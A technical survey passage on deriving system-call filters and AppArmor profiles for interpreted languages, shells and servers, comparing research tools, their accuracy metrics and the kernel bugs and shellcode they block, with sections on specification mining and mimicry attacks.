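A static-analysis tool for Nginx reads the same machine code that later serves requests. If the owner of the thumbnail service rewrites it in Python, the kernel runs the Python interpreter, and the service is a text file that the interpreter reads after it starts. The interpreter contains code to open sockets, start programs and change file permissions, because a script may use any of these. Its reachable set covers whatever any script could do, so the set is the same for the thumbnail service as for a script that prints one line.

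PHP, which about three quarters of websites use, has the same problem. Lei and Shue point out in *Making (Only) the Right Calls* that a filter for the whole PHP engine has to permit every call that the engine or its extensions can reach. PHP's `shell_exec` function runs a command, so the filter lets PHP start other programs even on a site whose scripts never call that function.

### From built-in functions to system calls

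A script normally reaches the kernel through functions that the interpreter provides. A given version of the interpreter has a fixed number of these built-in functions, and a tool can work out which system calls each one needs. If a script uses the built-in functions *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, its policy is:

P = E ∪ S(*b*₁) ∪ S(*b*₂) ∪ …

Here S(*b*) is the set of calls that *b* can make, and E is the set that the interpreter needs to run any script at all. If the Python version of the thumbnail service uses `open` and `os.ftruncate` but never `subprocess.run`, the policy includes `openat` and `ftruncate` and can leave out `execve`.

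Bulekov, Jahanshahi and Egele (2021), in *Saphire*, applied this method to PHP. Maquelin (2022), in *System Call Argument Filtering for Interpreted Languages*, describes the three stages of their tool:

1. It builds a call graph of the compiled interpreter and records which system calls each built-in function can reach. It also runs the interpreter to find the targets of indirect calls.
2. It parses the application's source code and lists the built-in functions that each script uses.
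3. It combines the two lists and creates a seccomp filter for each script.

The owner has to repeat the first stage only after an update to the interpreter. After an update to the application, repeating the other two stages is enough.

Bulekov and colleagues tested Saphire on 21 web applications and plugins with known vulnerabilities. Saphire prevented the exploits and slowed real applications by less than 2%. It caused no false denials in the harmless traffic that the researchers generated by hand and automatically.

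Filters for individual scripts are awkward to enforce. Once a PHP process has a filter for one script, it can't loosen the filter to run another script with different needs. According to Lei and Shue, the server must restart the process or keep a separate PHP engine for each script. One request may also run several scripts, which then share one filter.

Their own design switches between system-call lists during a request, much as SysComb does for compiled servers. A PHP extension notifies a kernel module whenever execution enters or leaves a script, and the module applies that script's list. The design stopped the attacks in all three classes they tested, with an overhead below 3%.

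Maquelin tried to extend Saphire to the arguments of system calls. Symbolic execution of the interpreter found restrictions for fewer than 10% of the arguments, and the resulting policies disrupted normal use. Recording the interpreter's calls gave restrictions for about 40%. Symbolic execution was difficult partly because the interpreter's path through its own code depends on the script, which the analysis didn't include.

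### Node.js and its layers

*HODOR* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar tool for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, usually on a server. A script that runs a command calls `exec`, a built-in JavaScript function. This leads to a C++ function, then to the C library and finally to the `execve` system call. HODOR builds a call graph for each layer and joins them.

Analysis can easily miss some calls in JavaScript, because programs often pass one function to another, which calls it later. For example, `map` applies a function to every element of a list, but the script contains no direct call to that function. HODOR adds the missing calls to its call graph for built-in functions that work this way. Without these additions, it would have missed system calls in 37 of 168 packages, which would probably have caused false denials.

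Other connections are too broad. Node.js sends many file operations through one C function, which chooses among them by a number. An ordinary analysis treats every choice as possible, so a script that only checks whether a file exists is also allowed the system calls for writing files. HODOR copies the function for each caller and deletes the choices the caller can't select. This and a similar treatment of function pointers cut the system-call lists to 71% of the length the standard tool produces.

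HODOR also makes separate lists for the main thread and for a pool of background threads that handles slow work. `readFileSync` reads a file on the main thread, while `readFile` uses the pool. New threads inherit the filter of the thread that creates them, so HODOR sets up the pool and its filter before it restricts the main thread.

Wang and colleagues collected 169 packages with vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code or commands. HODOR allowed an average of 66 of 335 system calls for the 168 packages that worked under it. Packages that let an attacker inject JavaScript needed about 41 calls, and those that allowed shell command injection needed about 78. Thirty-nine packages used no built-in modules, so they got only the 28 calls that Node.js itself needs on the main thread.

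The remaining package, `extra-asciinema`, crashed because it works with Python scripts that HODOR couldn't analyse. This was the only failure among the 169, but Wang and colleagues looked for failures with the same test suites they had used to help build the lists. On average, these suites ran about 34% of the code, counting the packages' dependencies. Three larger applications passed all 135 of their tests, but those tests covered only about 11% of the code, again counting dependencies.

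To test the filters, Wang and colleagues wrote attacks that do more damage than the published demonstrations, many of which only print a number or list a directory. They report that HODOR blocked 73.59% of the exploits overall and 62.08% of the dangerous ones against packages open to command injection. For packages open to JavaScript injection, they claim that it stopped every attack but then give a figure of 91.63%. Command injection is harder to stop because the package needs permission to start programs for its ordinary work.

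Each language needs its own map of built-in functions, which takes effort to produce. *Santa* (Pancholi, Kellas and colleagues, 2026) presents a language-independent way to learn policies for cloud microservices, the small services that make up a larger application.

### When text becomes code

JavaScript, PHP and Python can all run text as code, which JavaScript and PHP do with `eval`. If a script contains `eval(message)`, a static tool can detect that some code will run, but often not which built-in functions that code will use, because the text may not exist until a request arrives.

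HODOR deals with this by running the application's tests and adding the functions they call to the call graph. The resulting policy is therefore partly a mined policy, with the same risk of false denials.

Wang and colleagues argue that test coverage has little effect on HODOR, because packages with higher coverage don't have noticeably longer or shorter system-call lists. But different packages need different calls, so this comparison doesn't show whether any one list is missing a call that better tests would have found.

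A more cautious tool could assume that `eval` may use every built-in function, but the policy would then again allow every system call the interpreter can reach. Lei and Shue suggest a stricter policy that allows no system calls while `eval` runs. That works if the evaluated code only calculates something, but it causes false denials if the owner uses `eval` to load a module from disk.

Plugins cause a similar problem on a larger scale. When WordPress, the most widely used PHP system for managing websites, updates a plugin, it writes new scripts into its own code directory. Someone must then repeat Saphire's second and third stages. An owner could automate this for every new file, but attackers also exploit upload functions to place scripts in that directory, and the automatic analysis would allow those scripts every system call they need. If the server instead refuses every unknown script,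 each plugin update breaks part of the site until someone approves the new files.

Some packages also include compiled code, which can make system calls without using the interpreter's built-in functions. HODOR doesn't analyse these native extensions, and none of the packages in its test set used them, but Python programs often do. A Python thumbnail service would probably decode photographs with a compiled library, so its owner would need binary analysis as well as the map of built-in functions.

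### A child program keeps the filter

Code can also come from a separate program. The Node.js package `growl` displays a notification by running the command `notify-send`. The command's system calls don't appear in any call graph of the JavaScript code, but the command inherits the package's seccomp filter, and any filter it installs itself can only add restrictions. The package's filter must therefore allow the system calls needed by the package, every program it starts, and every program that those start in turn.

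HODOR finds the commands by running the application's tests, records their system calls with the tracing tool `strace`, and adds those calls to the main thread's list of allowed calls. This added 4,887 calls across 98 packages, or about 50 per package. The JavaScript code on the main thread can also make these calls, even if only the command needs them.

Child processes inherit the application's filter, which restricts what an attacker can do with an injected command. For example, version 1.8.0 of `growl` didn't check the text of its notifications, so an attacker could put another command inside a message, but that command would run under the same filter. However, printing a password file takes little more than opening, reading and writing, which most lists of permitted system calls allow. HODOR therefore also confines the application to its own directory, so that the attacker can't open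 files elsewhere.

### AppArmor's rules for started programs

AppArmor lets the owner choose the restrictions for each started program separately. The AppArmor manual lists these options, among others:

| Rule | Restrictions on the new program | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `ix` | The current profile | The profile must cover both programs, so each gets the other's permissions |
| `px` | Its own profile | Someone must write that profile, and the program can't start without it |
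| `cx` | A subprofile inside the current profile | Someone must write and maintain a version for this particular parent |
| `ux` | None from AppArmor | An attacker who controls the new program escapes the profile |
| `pix` | Its own profile, or the current one if it has none | A missing profile may cause false denials later |
| `pux` | Its own profile, or none | A missing profile removes the restrictions |

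With `px`, the parent can use the new program to do things that the parent's own profile forbids. If the thumbnail service can't use the network but can start a download program that can, an attacker who controls the service can use that program to fetch or send data. The separate profile limits what the download program can do, but not which requests the service makes of it.

The parent may also influence the new program through environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to its children. One of them, `LD_PRELOAD`, can make the child load a library that the parent chooses. The capital-letter forms `Px`, `Cx` and `Ux` remove such variables before the child starts.

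None of these rules applies to `eval`, because it runs code inside the existing process without starting a program. They also can't distinguish between two scripts that a shell starts with `python3 first.py` and `python3 second.py`. Both commands start the Python interpreter, so both scripts run under the same profile.

### A shell that runs next week's tests

A developer's shell combines these problems. Suppose its owner wants to allow it to start Git, which manages versions of the code, a C compiler, and the project's test suite. The developer will write some of the tests next week. A seccomp filter on the shell has to cover all of them:

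| Program | Examples of calls it needs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | `clone`, `execve`, `pipe2` | Start commands and connect them |
| Git | `socket`, `connect`, `rename` | Fetch changes and replace files |
| Compiler | `execve`, `unlink`, `chmod` | Start the linker, delete temporary files, make the result executable |
| Next week's tests | Unknown | Unknown |

The owner can analyse or record the first three programs, but no tool can analyse or record a test that doesn't exist yet. If next week's test starts a small web server, it needs `bind` and `listen`. A later test of a debugging tool may need `ptrace`, which lets one process control another. If the filter doesn't allow these calls, the tests fail even if the developer's code is correct.

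Each time this happens, the owner can add the missing call and restart the shell, but every other program then gets the call too. The compiler can now accept network connections, and Git can use `ptrace`. Taking a call off the list later is also hard, because some other test may depend on it by then.

The list of allowed system calls is already long before any unknown tests run, because a combined list is at least as long as the longest list that went into it. An owner who doesn't want to fix the list for each new test has to allow nearly everything an ordinary program might need, as Docker's default profile does. A coding agent, a language model that works on software by choosing and running commands, uses a shell in the same way and may write the tests itself.

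With AppArmor, the owner can avoid some of this by separating the programs. The shell's profile could contain these rules:

```
/usr/bin/git             Px,
/usr/bin/gcc             Cx -> compile,
/home/dev/app/build/**   Px -> app_tests,
```

Git gets its own profile with network access, and the compiler gets the subprofile `compile`, which has no network access. The last rule gives the profile `app_tests` to any program in the build directory, including programs that the compiler hasn't produced yet.

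The owner still has to decide what `app_tests` permits. If it permits no network access, the test with the web server fails. If it permits broad access, anything else that ends up in the build directory gets that access too, so anyone who can change the source code can run any program with those permissions. Git also needs rules for the programs it starts, because it can run scripts called hooks before or after operations such as a commit.

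Combining seccomp with AppArmor can undo the separation between programs' profiles. A process without administrator rights must set a flag named `no_new_privs` before it installs a seccomp filter, and its children inherit the flag. AppArmor then blocks a change of profile unless it can verify that the new profile allows no more than the current one. If Git's profile includes network access and the shell's doesn't, the shell can no longer start Git under Git's profile. The owner can either give the shell network access, which broadens its profile again, or have a process with administrator rights install the filter without setting the flag.

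## How accurate are derived policies, and which attacks do they stop?

Researchers who evaluate a policy tool usually compare its list of allowed calls with a second list, containing the calls the program ought to be able to make. *Precision* is the share of the allowed calls that are on the second list. *Recall* is the share of the second list that the policy allows. If P is the policy, I is the intended set and vertical bars count the members of a set, then:

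precision = |P ∩ I| / |P|

recall = |P ∩ I| / |I|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Excess permissions lower precision, false denials lower recall, and F1 is low if either of them is low.

For the thumbnail service, the mined policy allows four of the five intended calls plus `socket`, so its precision and recall are both 4/5, and its F1 is 0.80. The static policy allows all five plus `socket` and `execve`, so its precision is 5/7, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.83.

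These scores are close, but one policy breaks the recovery routine and the other lets an attacker start programs. F1 weights a false denial the same as an excess permission, and `execve` the same as a harmless call such as `getpid`. An owner who can't accept false denials therefore has to check recall separately.

### The missing ground truth

Nobody has a list of the system calls a program like Nginx is meant to make. Canella and colleagues write that a reliable list of the calls a program needs would require time-consuming formal proofs. Evaluators usually record the calls a program makes while running its test suite and treat that recording as the correct answer. To evaluate a static tool, they compare the calls it identifies as reachable with the calls recorded during the tests.

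The thumbnail service shows what can go wrong:

| Policy | F1 against the intended set | F1 against the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mined | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Static | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The mined policy gets a perfect score against the trace because it is a copy of the trace. The static policy's score stays the same, but `ftruncate` now counts as an excess permission and `socket` as correct.

If the tests never trigger a system call that the program needs, a static tool that finds the call gets a lower precision score, and a tool that misses it loses no recall. Rostamipoor and colleagues found several such calls in Nginx by hand. Nginx uses `lstat` only to display directory listings, and `getsockopt` and `getsockname` only to pass open connections to a newer version of itself.

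Test suites for large programs cover much, but not all, of the code. Canella and colleagues measured line coverage of 59% for FFmpeg, a video tool, and 77% for both Memcached and Redis.

The choice of tests can also change a tool's score a lot. Canella and colleagues recorded 42 system calls from Redis with its test suite, and their analyser allowed 93, which gives a precision of 45%. Selyem (2024), in *Exploring automated system call sandbox policy generation*, ran a short Redis benchmark and recorded 27 calls. The analyser's list of 93 would have a precision of at most 29% against that recording. The two recordings may come from different versions of Redis, but the workload probably accounts for much of the difference.

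### B-Side against two earlier tools

Thévenon and colleagues compared B-Side with sysfilter and Chestnut's analyser, which also work without source code. They traced the full test suites of Redis, Nginx, HAProxy, Memcached, Lighttpd and SQLite, and checked each tool's list of system calls against the traces. They then ran the tools on 557 Debian programs, of which 231 were statically linked, so each contained its own copy of the library code it used.

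| Result | B-Side | sysfilter | Chestnut's analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed calls that the tests made | No | Yes | Yes, but fewer than sysfilter |
| F1 on the six applications | 0.78 to 0.88 | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| Reported average F1 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Failures on 231 statically linked programs | 4 | 230 | 227 |
| Failures on 326 dynamically linked programs | 112 | 218 | 20 |

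B-Side's recall was 1 on all six applications, so its precision equals F1 / (2 − F1). For Redis and Nginx, where F1 was 0.80, precision was about 0.67. About a third of the calls that B-Side allowed these two programs therefore never appeared in the tests, and the traces can't show how many of those calls the programs sometimes need.

Chestnut missed fewer calls than sysfilter largely because it allowed at least 268 calls for each application, and a list that long can include most of the right calls by accident.

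For the Debian programs, B-Side's policies allow 43 system calls on average, compared with 95 for sysfilter's and 271 for Chestnut's. But sysfilter's average includes only the 109 programs it finished, so the three averages don't all cover the same programs.

The failure rates are also specific to this sample of programs with their own `syscall` instructions. sysfilter failed on 80% of them, compared with about 10% in its own Debian study, partly because many were static programs of a kind it doesn't support. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary C programs.

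### Two student comparisons

Two bachelor's theses from TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, provide small independent tests of the older tools. Selyem counted how many calls each tool would block for three programs, on a system with 373 calls:

| Tool | `ls` | SQLite | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selyem's own tracer | 345 | 341 | 346 |
| Chestnut's compiler | 318 | 296 | 286 |
| sysfilter | 293 | 269 | 275 |
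| Confine | 201 | 188 | 189 |
| Chestnut's analyser, simple script, static programs | 319 | 298 | 292 |
| Chestnut's analyser, simple script, dynamic programs | 93 | 99 | 99 |

The tracer blocked the most because its policies were based on the least program behavior. For `ls`, it recorded only eight test cases. Selyem didn't check whether the programs still worked under any of the filters, so a high number in this table could come from either a precise policy or one that breaks the program.

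The last row may explain why Chestnut did so badly against B-Side. Chestnut's analyser has a simple script and a slower one that builds a call graph. On the dynamically linked version of Redis, the simple script blocked 99 calls and allowed 274. That is close to what Thévenon and colleagues found, and their paper's description of Chestnut links to the simple script. Canella and colleagues had reported only 93 allowed calls for Redis, so Thévenon and colleagues may have tested a weaker version of the method. Selyem couldn't settle this because the slower script produced no usable list for any of the dynamically linked programs.

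The other thesis, by van der Mark (2024), *An analysis of system call set extraction tools on configurable Linux binaries*, tested BusyBox, a single program that contains compact versions of many Linux commands. Developers choose which commands to include when they compile it. These are the numbers of calls that each tool allowed for three builds, with and without debug symbols:

| Build | Chestnut's analyser, either version | sysfilter, no symbols | sysfilter, with symbols | Confine, no symbols |
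|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 58 | 46 | 62 | 146 |
| Default | 156 | 50 | 173 | 231 |
| Nearly everything, without debugging options | 178 | Did not finish | 47 | 237 |

Confine's lists are long because it analyses every program that runs in the container, not just BusyBox.

van der Mark concludes that sysfilter outperforms Chestnut's analyser on programs without symbols. But the thesis compares only the sizes of the lists, and a shorter list is better only if it's complete. With symbols, sysfilter allowed 47 calls for the largest build and 62 for the smallest, which makes little sense, since the largest build can do far more. sysfilter probably lost track of part of the program. Canella and colleagues had seen this happen in their own tests, where sysfilter's pruning removed a program's main function and everything that depended on it. It found 15 calls in BusyBox with pruning and 152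 without.

The two tools also produced different lists for `cat`, which prints files. Chestnut's analyser allowed 48 calls and sysfilter allowed 47, but only 31 were on both lists. If both lists were complete, `cat` would need at most those 31, and about a third of each list would be excess. A filter that allowed only the shared calls could stop `cat` from working if either list was incomplete.

### Six months with one filter

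Canella and colleagues also compiled Nginx with Chestnut's compiler and used it to host a website for six months. The filter allowed 105 different system calls. The server handled about 100,000 requests, and the filter never blocked a call.

By the rule of three, this gives 95% confidence that the filter would block fewer than about three requests in 100,000, provided that requests are independent and future ones are similar. But errors tend to cluster, so requests to one website are hardly independent. If each day counts as one trial, the study has about 180 trials, and the upper limit is roughly 1.7% of days with a blocked request.

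After start-up, Nginx made only 48 of the 105 system calls that the filter allowed in testing. The result shows that a permissive static policy can run without problems on one small website, but a tighter policy would be more likely to fail.

### Calls that a program makes but doesn't need

A trace can also contain calls that the program could do without. Researchers noticed this while working out which Linux calls a new operating system must implement first to run existing Linux programs. *Loupe* (2023) studies this question for 116 applications.

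Loupe records an application's system calls and also interferes with them, because a recording alone doesn't show which calls the application needs. It can *stub* a call by returning an error as if the system didn't support it, or *fake* it by reporting success without doing anything. If the application still passes its tests, the operating system's developers can postpone implementing that call. Many of the calls that applications make can be stubbed or faked this way.

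The thumbnail service probably doesn't need its `socket` call. If the call returns an error, the crash reporter can't connect, but the service can still make thumbnails. A trace can therefore include calls that the program never needs, and it can also omit calls that the program needs when something goes wrong, such as `ftruncate`.

A program may have more than one minimal set of system calls. Suppose a server tries `accept4` to take a new connection and falls back to `accept` if that fails. It needs only one of the two, so a tool that removes calls one at a time would end up with a different list depending on which it tried to remove first.

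A seccomp filter can return an error for a blocked call, so an owner could tighten a policy by blocking calls and testing whether the application still works. However, the resulting policy is only as reliable as the tests. A database uses `fsync` to make sure that data has reached the disk. If a tool fakes the call by reporting success without running it, the database may pass every test and then lose data in a power cut. Faking `setuid` is even riskier, because a server that uses it to give up administrator rights would keep them.

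### Kernel bugs put out of reach

None of these measures shows how much protection a filter gives. To estimate that, an evaluator can collect known kernel vulnerabilities and identify the system calls an attacker needs to trigger each one. If the policy blocks a necessary call, the evaluator counts the vulnerability as out of reach.

Rostamipoor and colleagues prefer counting vulnerabilities to counting exploits, which are programs that attack vulnerabilities. Many exploits can use the same vulnerability, and making it unreachable defeats all of them.

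| Tool | Vulnerabilities | Programs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chestnut, compiler | 175 | 18 | 84% blocked for small utilities, 38% for larger programs |
| Chestnut, analyser | 175 | 18 | 82% blocked for small utilities, 36% for larger programs |
| B-Side | 36 | Debian programs | Each blocked for 90% of programs on average |
| SysPart | 36 | 6 servers | 36% to 78% blocked, depending on the server |
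| Confine | 42 | 27 containers | 7 blocked on average, or 22 with its stricter filter and argument limits |

These results depend heavily on which vulnerabilities were chosen. B-Side's set contains many bugs in rarely used calls such as `bpf` and `keyctl`, which almost any tailored policy blocks. Confine's set contains many in `ioctl`, `socket` and `clone`, which most of the containers need, so Confine could block those bugs only by limiting the calls' arguments. Exploiting one bug in virtual-machine support, for example, requires calling `ioctl` with a particular value, which Confine ruled out in 24 of the 27 containers.

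A single system call can also greatly affect the score. In Rajagopalan and colleagues' test of SysPart, 12 of the 36 vulnerabilities involve `execve`. The source-code tool from the 2020 study of server phases blocked these in four of the six servers, while SysPart blocked most of them in only two. If SysPart could remove `execve` from one more server, it would block up to 12 more of the 36 vulnerabilities there.

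At least one of B-Side's protection figures looks wrong. Thévenon and colleagues count 100% of the programs as protected against a vulnerability that an attacker can trigger with either `execve` or `execveat`, but their filters block `execve` in only 61% of the programs. The 100% figure seems to include programs whose filters block only one of the two calls, which leaves an attacker free to use the other.

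Attackers could not reach many of these bugs even without a tailored policy. In a broader count based on the kernel's call graph, Rostamipoor and colleagues found that Docker's default profile already blocks 25 vulnerabilities. Confine's policies blocked another 20 across all the containers together. An owner who already uses Docker gains only the additional protection, so comparing a derived policy with no filter exaggerates the benefit.

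### Testing attackers' code

Evaluators can also test a filter against shellcode, the instructions that an attacker runs after taking over a program. Rajagopalan and colleagues used 535 samples that Ghavamnia and colleagues had used earlier, and counted a sample as stopped if the filter blocked at least one system call it makes.

The obvious objection is that the attacker can rewrite the shellcode. If a filter blocks `open` but allows `openat`, changing a few instructions is enough. `accept4` can replace `accept`, and `write` can send data over a connection as well as `sendto` can. Rajagopalan and colleagues therefore counted again and treated a call as blocked only if the filter also blocked all its equivalents. The averages below cover the six servers:

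| Tool | Average, ignoring equivalents | Average, counting equivalents | Nginx, ignoring equivalents | Nginx, counting equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sysfilter | 38% | 25% | 35% | 13% |
| SysPart | 64% | 54% | 54% | 30% |
| Source-code tool, after repairs | 71% | 63% | 68% | 48% |

SysPart stops 30% to 77% of samples when attackers can substitute equivalent system calls. The headline range, 54% to 79%, ignores these substitutes. The lower range is the better guide, since an attacker blocked by a filter will presumably try the alternatives. It may still be too optimistic, because it covers only direct substitutes from a fixed list, and an attacker may reach the same goal with a different combination of allowed calls.

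Canella and colleagues accept that their filters leave some attacks possible. For example, an attacker who controls a privileged program that can open and write files could add their own login key. They argue that the filters still prevent other attacks and so are better than no filter.

This reply is stronger for kernel bugs than for shellcode. An attacker can open a file with any call that does so, but has to reach the buggy code to exploit a kernel bug. In 2017, a bug in `waitid`, which waits for a child process, let attackers escape from containers. Other calls that wait for a child process wouldn't have worked, because the faulty check was in `waitid` itself. Confine's stricter filter blocks `waitid` in 22 of the 27 containers. It would have protected those 22 before anyone knew about the bug, which is when policies like this are most useful.

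Some equivalent calls, such as `execve` and `execveat`, can lead to the same faulty code. Canella and colleagues therefore added substitute calls to their list, which increased the number of ways to trigger the 175 vulnerabilities from 231 to 320. They counted a vulnerability as fully blocked only if the filter stopped every way to trigger it. The compiler's filter for Nginx fully blocked 32% of the vulnerabilities.

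The protection also depends on which calls a policy removes, not just how many. Three of the bugs in B-Side's set are in `setsockopt`, which changes the settings of a network connection. They remained reachable in 46% of the programs because many programs need that call. Confine's call lists left one of these bugs reachable in all 27 of its containers, but its argument limits blocked it in seven.

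## Why does a derived policy describe behaviour rather than intention?

Suppose two companies run the same version of the thumbnail service. One wants to block the crash reporter because the photographs are private and nobody has checked what the reports contain. The other pays the reporter's maker for support and wants the maker to receive every report. Both companies record the service with the same tool and test photographs, and in both runs the service opens the reporter's connection at start-up. The recordings contain the same calls, so the tool writes the same policy for both companies. That policy allows `socket`, which is an excess permission at the first company and a correct rule at the second.

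A better tool would not solve this, for the following reasons:

1. A recording contains the operations that the program performed.
2. Whether an operation should have happened depends on what the owner wants, and the recording doesn't contain that.
3. A tool that works only from the recording has to treat two identical recordings alike. If their owners want different things, the policy is wrong for at least one of them.

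The tool computes a policy only from a recording, so two companies with the same recording get the same policy. If one company intends to allow `socket` and the other doesn't, that policy can't match both intentions.

A recording can still be evidence of what an owner wants. Both companies chose this program because it does roughly what they need, and they also chose the test photographs, so they probably want most of the recorded operations. But a tool that makes this inference relies on an assumption about how people choose and test software, which is not in the recorded data.

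### Three ways to miss the intention

The mined policy for the thumbnail service wrongly blocks `ftruncate` and wrongly allows `socket`. A policy can also fail even if the owner would approve every rule in it.

Suppose Anna uploads a photograph that exploits a flaw in the image library and gives her control of the service. Because the service makes thumbnails for all users, its AppArmor profile lets it read everything below `/srv/photos` and write everything below `/srv/thumbnails`. Anna can therefore copy Ben's private photographs into her own thumbnail folder and download them from there. The owner wants the service to be able to read Ben's photographs and write to Anna's folder, but not to copy Ben's photographs into Anna's folder.

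This theft doesn't count as an excess permission, because both operations are in the intended set. A policy could have perfect precision and recall against that set and still allow the theft.

| Failure | Example | Mined policy | Policy from static analysis | Effect of recording for longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted but unseen | `ftruncate` after a crash | Blocks it | Allows it if the analysis is complete | May fix it |
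| Present but unwanted | The crash reporter's `socket` | Allows it | Allows it | None |
| Allowed for one purpose, used for another | Copying Ben's photographs for Anna | Allows it | Allows it | None |

Static analysis avoids only the failure in the first row, because code can contain behaviour that its owner doesn't want. If somebody hides in a library a function that steals passwords, and the program can reach it, a complete analysis will add that function's system calls to the allowlist. The two companies have the same code, so static analysis gives them the same policy too.

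### Learning rules from common behaviour

To find bugs, researchers have also tried to infer what programs should do. Verification tools can search a program's possible executions for errors, but somebody has to define what counts as an error, and programmers rarely write that down formally. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) proposed learning the rules from recordings of working programs, a method they called specification mining.

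Their first example is a network server that should create a socket, wait for connections, answer them and close the socket. Under a rare condition, the server returns without closing it. Most recorded runs don't trigger that condition, so they contain the correct sequence. Once the miner has learned the sequence, a verification tool can search the code for a path that breaks it and find the bug.

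The miner works in these steps:

1. It records the program's calls with their arguments and results.
2. It links calls that use the same object, such as a `bind` call that uses the socket number returned by an earlier `socket` call.
3. It cuts the recording into short groups of linked calls.
4. It learns a state machine, a diagram of which call can follow which, and notes how often the program takes each path.
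5. It removes the rarely used paths and gives the result to a person to check.

The method assumes that common behaviour is often correct. Ammons and colleagues show why they need an assumption like this. Without one, the task is to find exactly the correct groups of calls from any unlabelled recordings, which is impossible because the same recordings could occur whatever the correct set was. They therefore assume that correct behaviour is frequent and incorrect behaviour is rare.

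Ammons and colleagues tested the miner on programs for X11, a windowing system used on Unix. A rule in the X11 manual about copying and pasting requires a program that claims the current selection to pass along the time of the event that led to the claim. When they trained the miner on all the programs, it couldn't find this rule because several programs broke it.

The researchers started again with one program whose recording looked correct, then added the others one at a time. An expert examined each new recording that didn't fit the rule learned so far, which happened with 11 of the remaining 15 programs. Six of the 11 were correct, but the learned rule was too narrow to cover them. Two had bugs. The other three broke the manual's rule harmlessly, because they used the selection mechanism to exchange messages of their own.

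The final rule closely matched the manual, and the process found two real bugs. But the expert couldn't tell from a mismatch alone which of the three explanations was right. To decide, the expert compared the recordings with the manual, which stated the intended behaviour and was written independently of the recordings.

### When common behaviour is a good guide

The premise is most reasonable when many programmers have used the same interface independently. If 50 programs close their sockets and one doesn't, the odd one out probably has a bug. *Topic 7*, a set of teaching notes on inferring software properties, describes this as taking a vote among programmers. The premise is also more reasonable when mistakes have visible effects, because programmers will have fixed most of them before anyone records a run.

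A policy mined from one program lacks such a vote, because even a thousand runs of the thumbnail service repeat the decisions of the same few developers. A miner that removed rare behaviour would keep `socket`, because the crash reporter connects in every run without any visible fault. It would drop `ftruncate` even if the recording included a recovery after a crash, because such recoveries are rare. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) similarly note that frequent use in past records doesn't show that a permission is necessary.

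Mistakes also have different consequences. If a bug-finding tool learns a wrong rule, a programmer dismisses the resulting false alarm, whereas a wrong rule in a system-call policy can take effect without anyone reviewing it.

### Attacks that look like normal behaviour

An attacker who knows what behaviour a learned model accepts can try to do harm using only that behaviour. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, named this a mimicry attack. They studied pH, which is descended from the detector by Forrest and colleagues and learns short patterns of system calls. When a program produces unfamiliar patterns, pH slows it down and alerts the administrator.

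Wagner and Soto assume that the attacker has already taken control of the program without making an unusual system call. They also assume the attacker knows roughly which patterns pH has learned, since the same software behaves similarly on other machines. The attacker can then arrange the harmful calls so that they form only familiar patterns, and fill the gaps with calls that have no useful effect. Wagner and Soto argue that almost any system call can serve as filler.

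Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file server that handled hundreds of large downloads over two days, and it detected a published attack on that server. They then used a program to search for a version of the attack that pH would accept. The search found none at first, because the original attack started a command shell with `execve`, and no sequence of familiar patterns included that call. When they changed the attack to add an administrator account directly, the search found a version with no unfamiliar patterns.

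They didn't turn this sequence into a working attack or run it against a machine protected by pH. A second, stricter detector also accepted the sequence. The experiment covers one attack on one server program, so it shows that mimicry can be possible but not how often it would succeed.

A seccomp allowlist is easier for an attacker to satisfy than pH because it ignores the order of calls, so the attacker doesn't need to add filler calls. Checking the calls' arguments helps, but almost all the detectors of the time ignored them, so they couldn't distinguish reading a library from changing the password file. An AppArmor profile can distinguish them, but it would still allow Anna's theft, which uses only permitted files.

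Some attacks need no unusual operations. Wagner and Soto give the example of a hijacked mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email. A hijacked thumbnail service could put the wrong picture in each thumbnail while making the same system calls as before.

### What freezing tested behaviour achieves

Wagner and Soto's attacker had to give up the command shell because the file server had never started one during training. A mined policy can therefore restrict an attacker even though nobody has stated what the program is for. In effect, an owner who enforces the policy decides that the program may do only what it did in the tests. This is a rough statement of intention, but often good enough for a program that behaved well while the owner recorded it.

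A mined policy can also reveal changes. Suppose an update to the image library adds code that starts another program. The policy blocks `execve`, and the denial alerts the owner, who can check whether the change is legitimate. This benefit disappears if a tool automatically derives a new policy after each update. A new recording would probably include the `execve` call, and static analysis would find it in the code, so either policy would allow it.

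The owner can also correct a mined policy before enforcing it. A list of 70 or 100 calls is short enough to read, and a reviewer who finds `socket` on the list for a thumbnail service can ask why it is there. But most entries are harder to judge, because innocent and malicious programs both need calls such as `openat`.

### A test of human review

Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, tested whether people could create good policies with SELinux, AppArmor and a system of their own, FBAC-LSM. The first two systems derive rules from what a program does. With FBAC-LSM, the user chooses descriptions of what the program is for, such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and fills in details such as the download folder. The system turns these into low-level rules without running the program.

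The study analysed the results of 39 people, mainly information technology students and members of a Linux user group and a security association. Each person used all three systems in random order, after watching videos that explained them. They had to confine two programs:

- **Opera**, a web browser, which should be able to open web pages, download files and join online chats.
- **KSirtet**, a game like Tetris, which the instructions described as a download from an unauthenticated website. The researchers had modified it to behave like a Trojan horse, so it tried to read passwords, change system files and contact other machines.

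The researchers then replaced each program with one that tried to reach the same sensitive resources, and counted the successful attempts. They had set the machines' ordinary file permissions too loosely so that the results would depend on the policies.

| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average usability rating out of 100 | 35 | 55 | 70 |
| Average time spent | 45 minutes | 29 minutes | 40 minutes |
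| Participants who enforced a policy for Opera | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| Enforced policies under which Opera ran | 3 of 7 | 14 of 25 | 34 of 35 |
| Participants who enforced a policy for the game | 2 of 9 | 27 of 38 | 32 of 39 |
| Enforced policies under which the game ran | 2 of 2 | 19 of 27 | 32 of 32 |
| Machines on which the game could read the password file | 9 of 9 | 28 of 38 | 9 of 39 |

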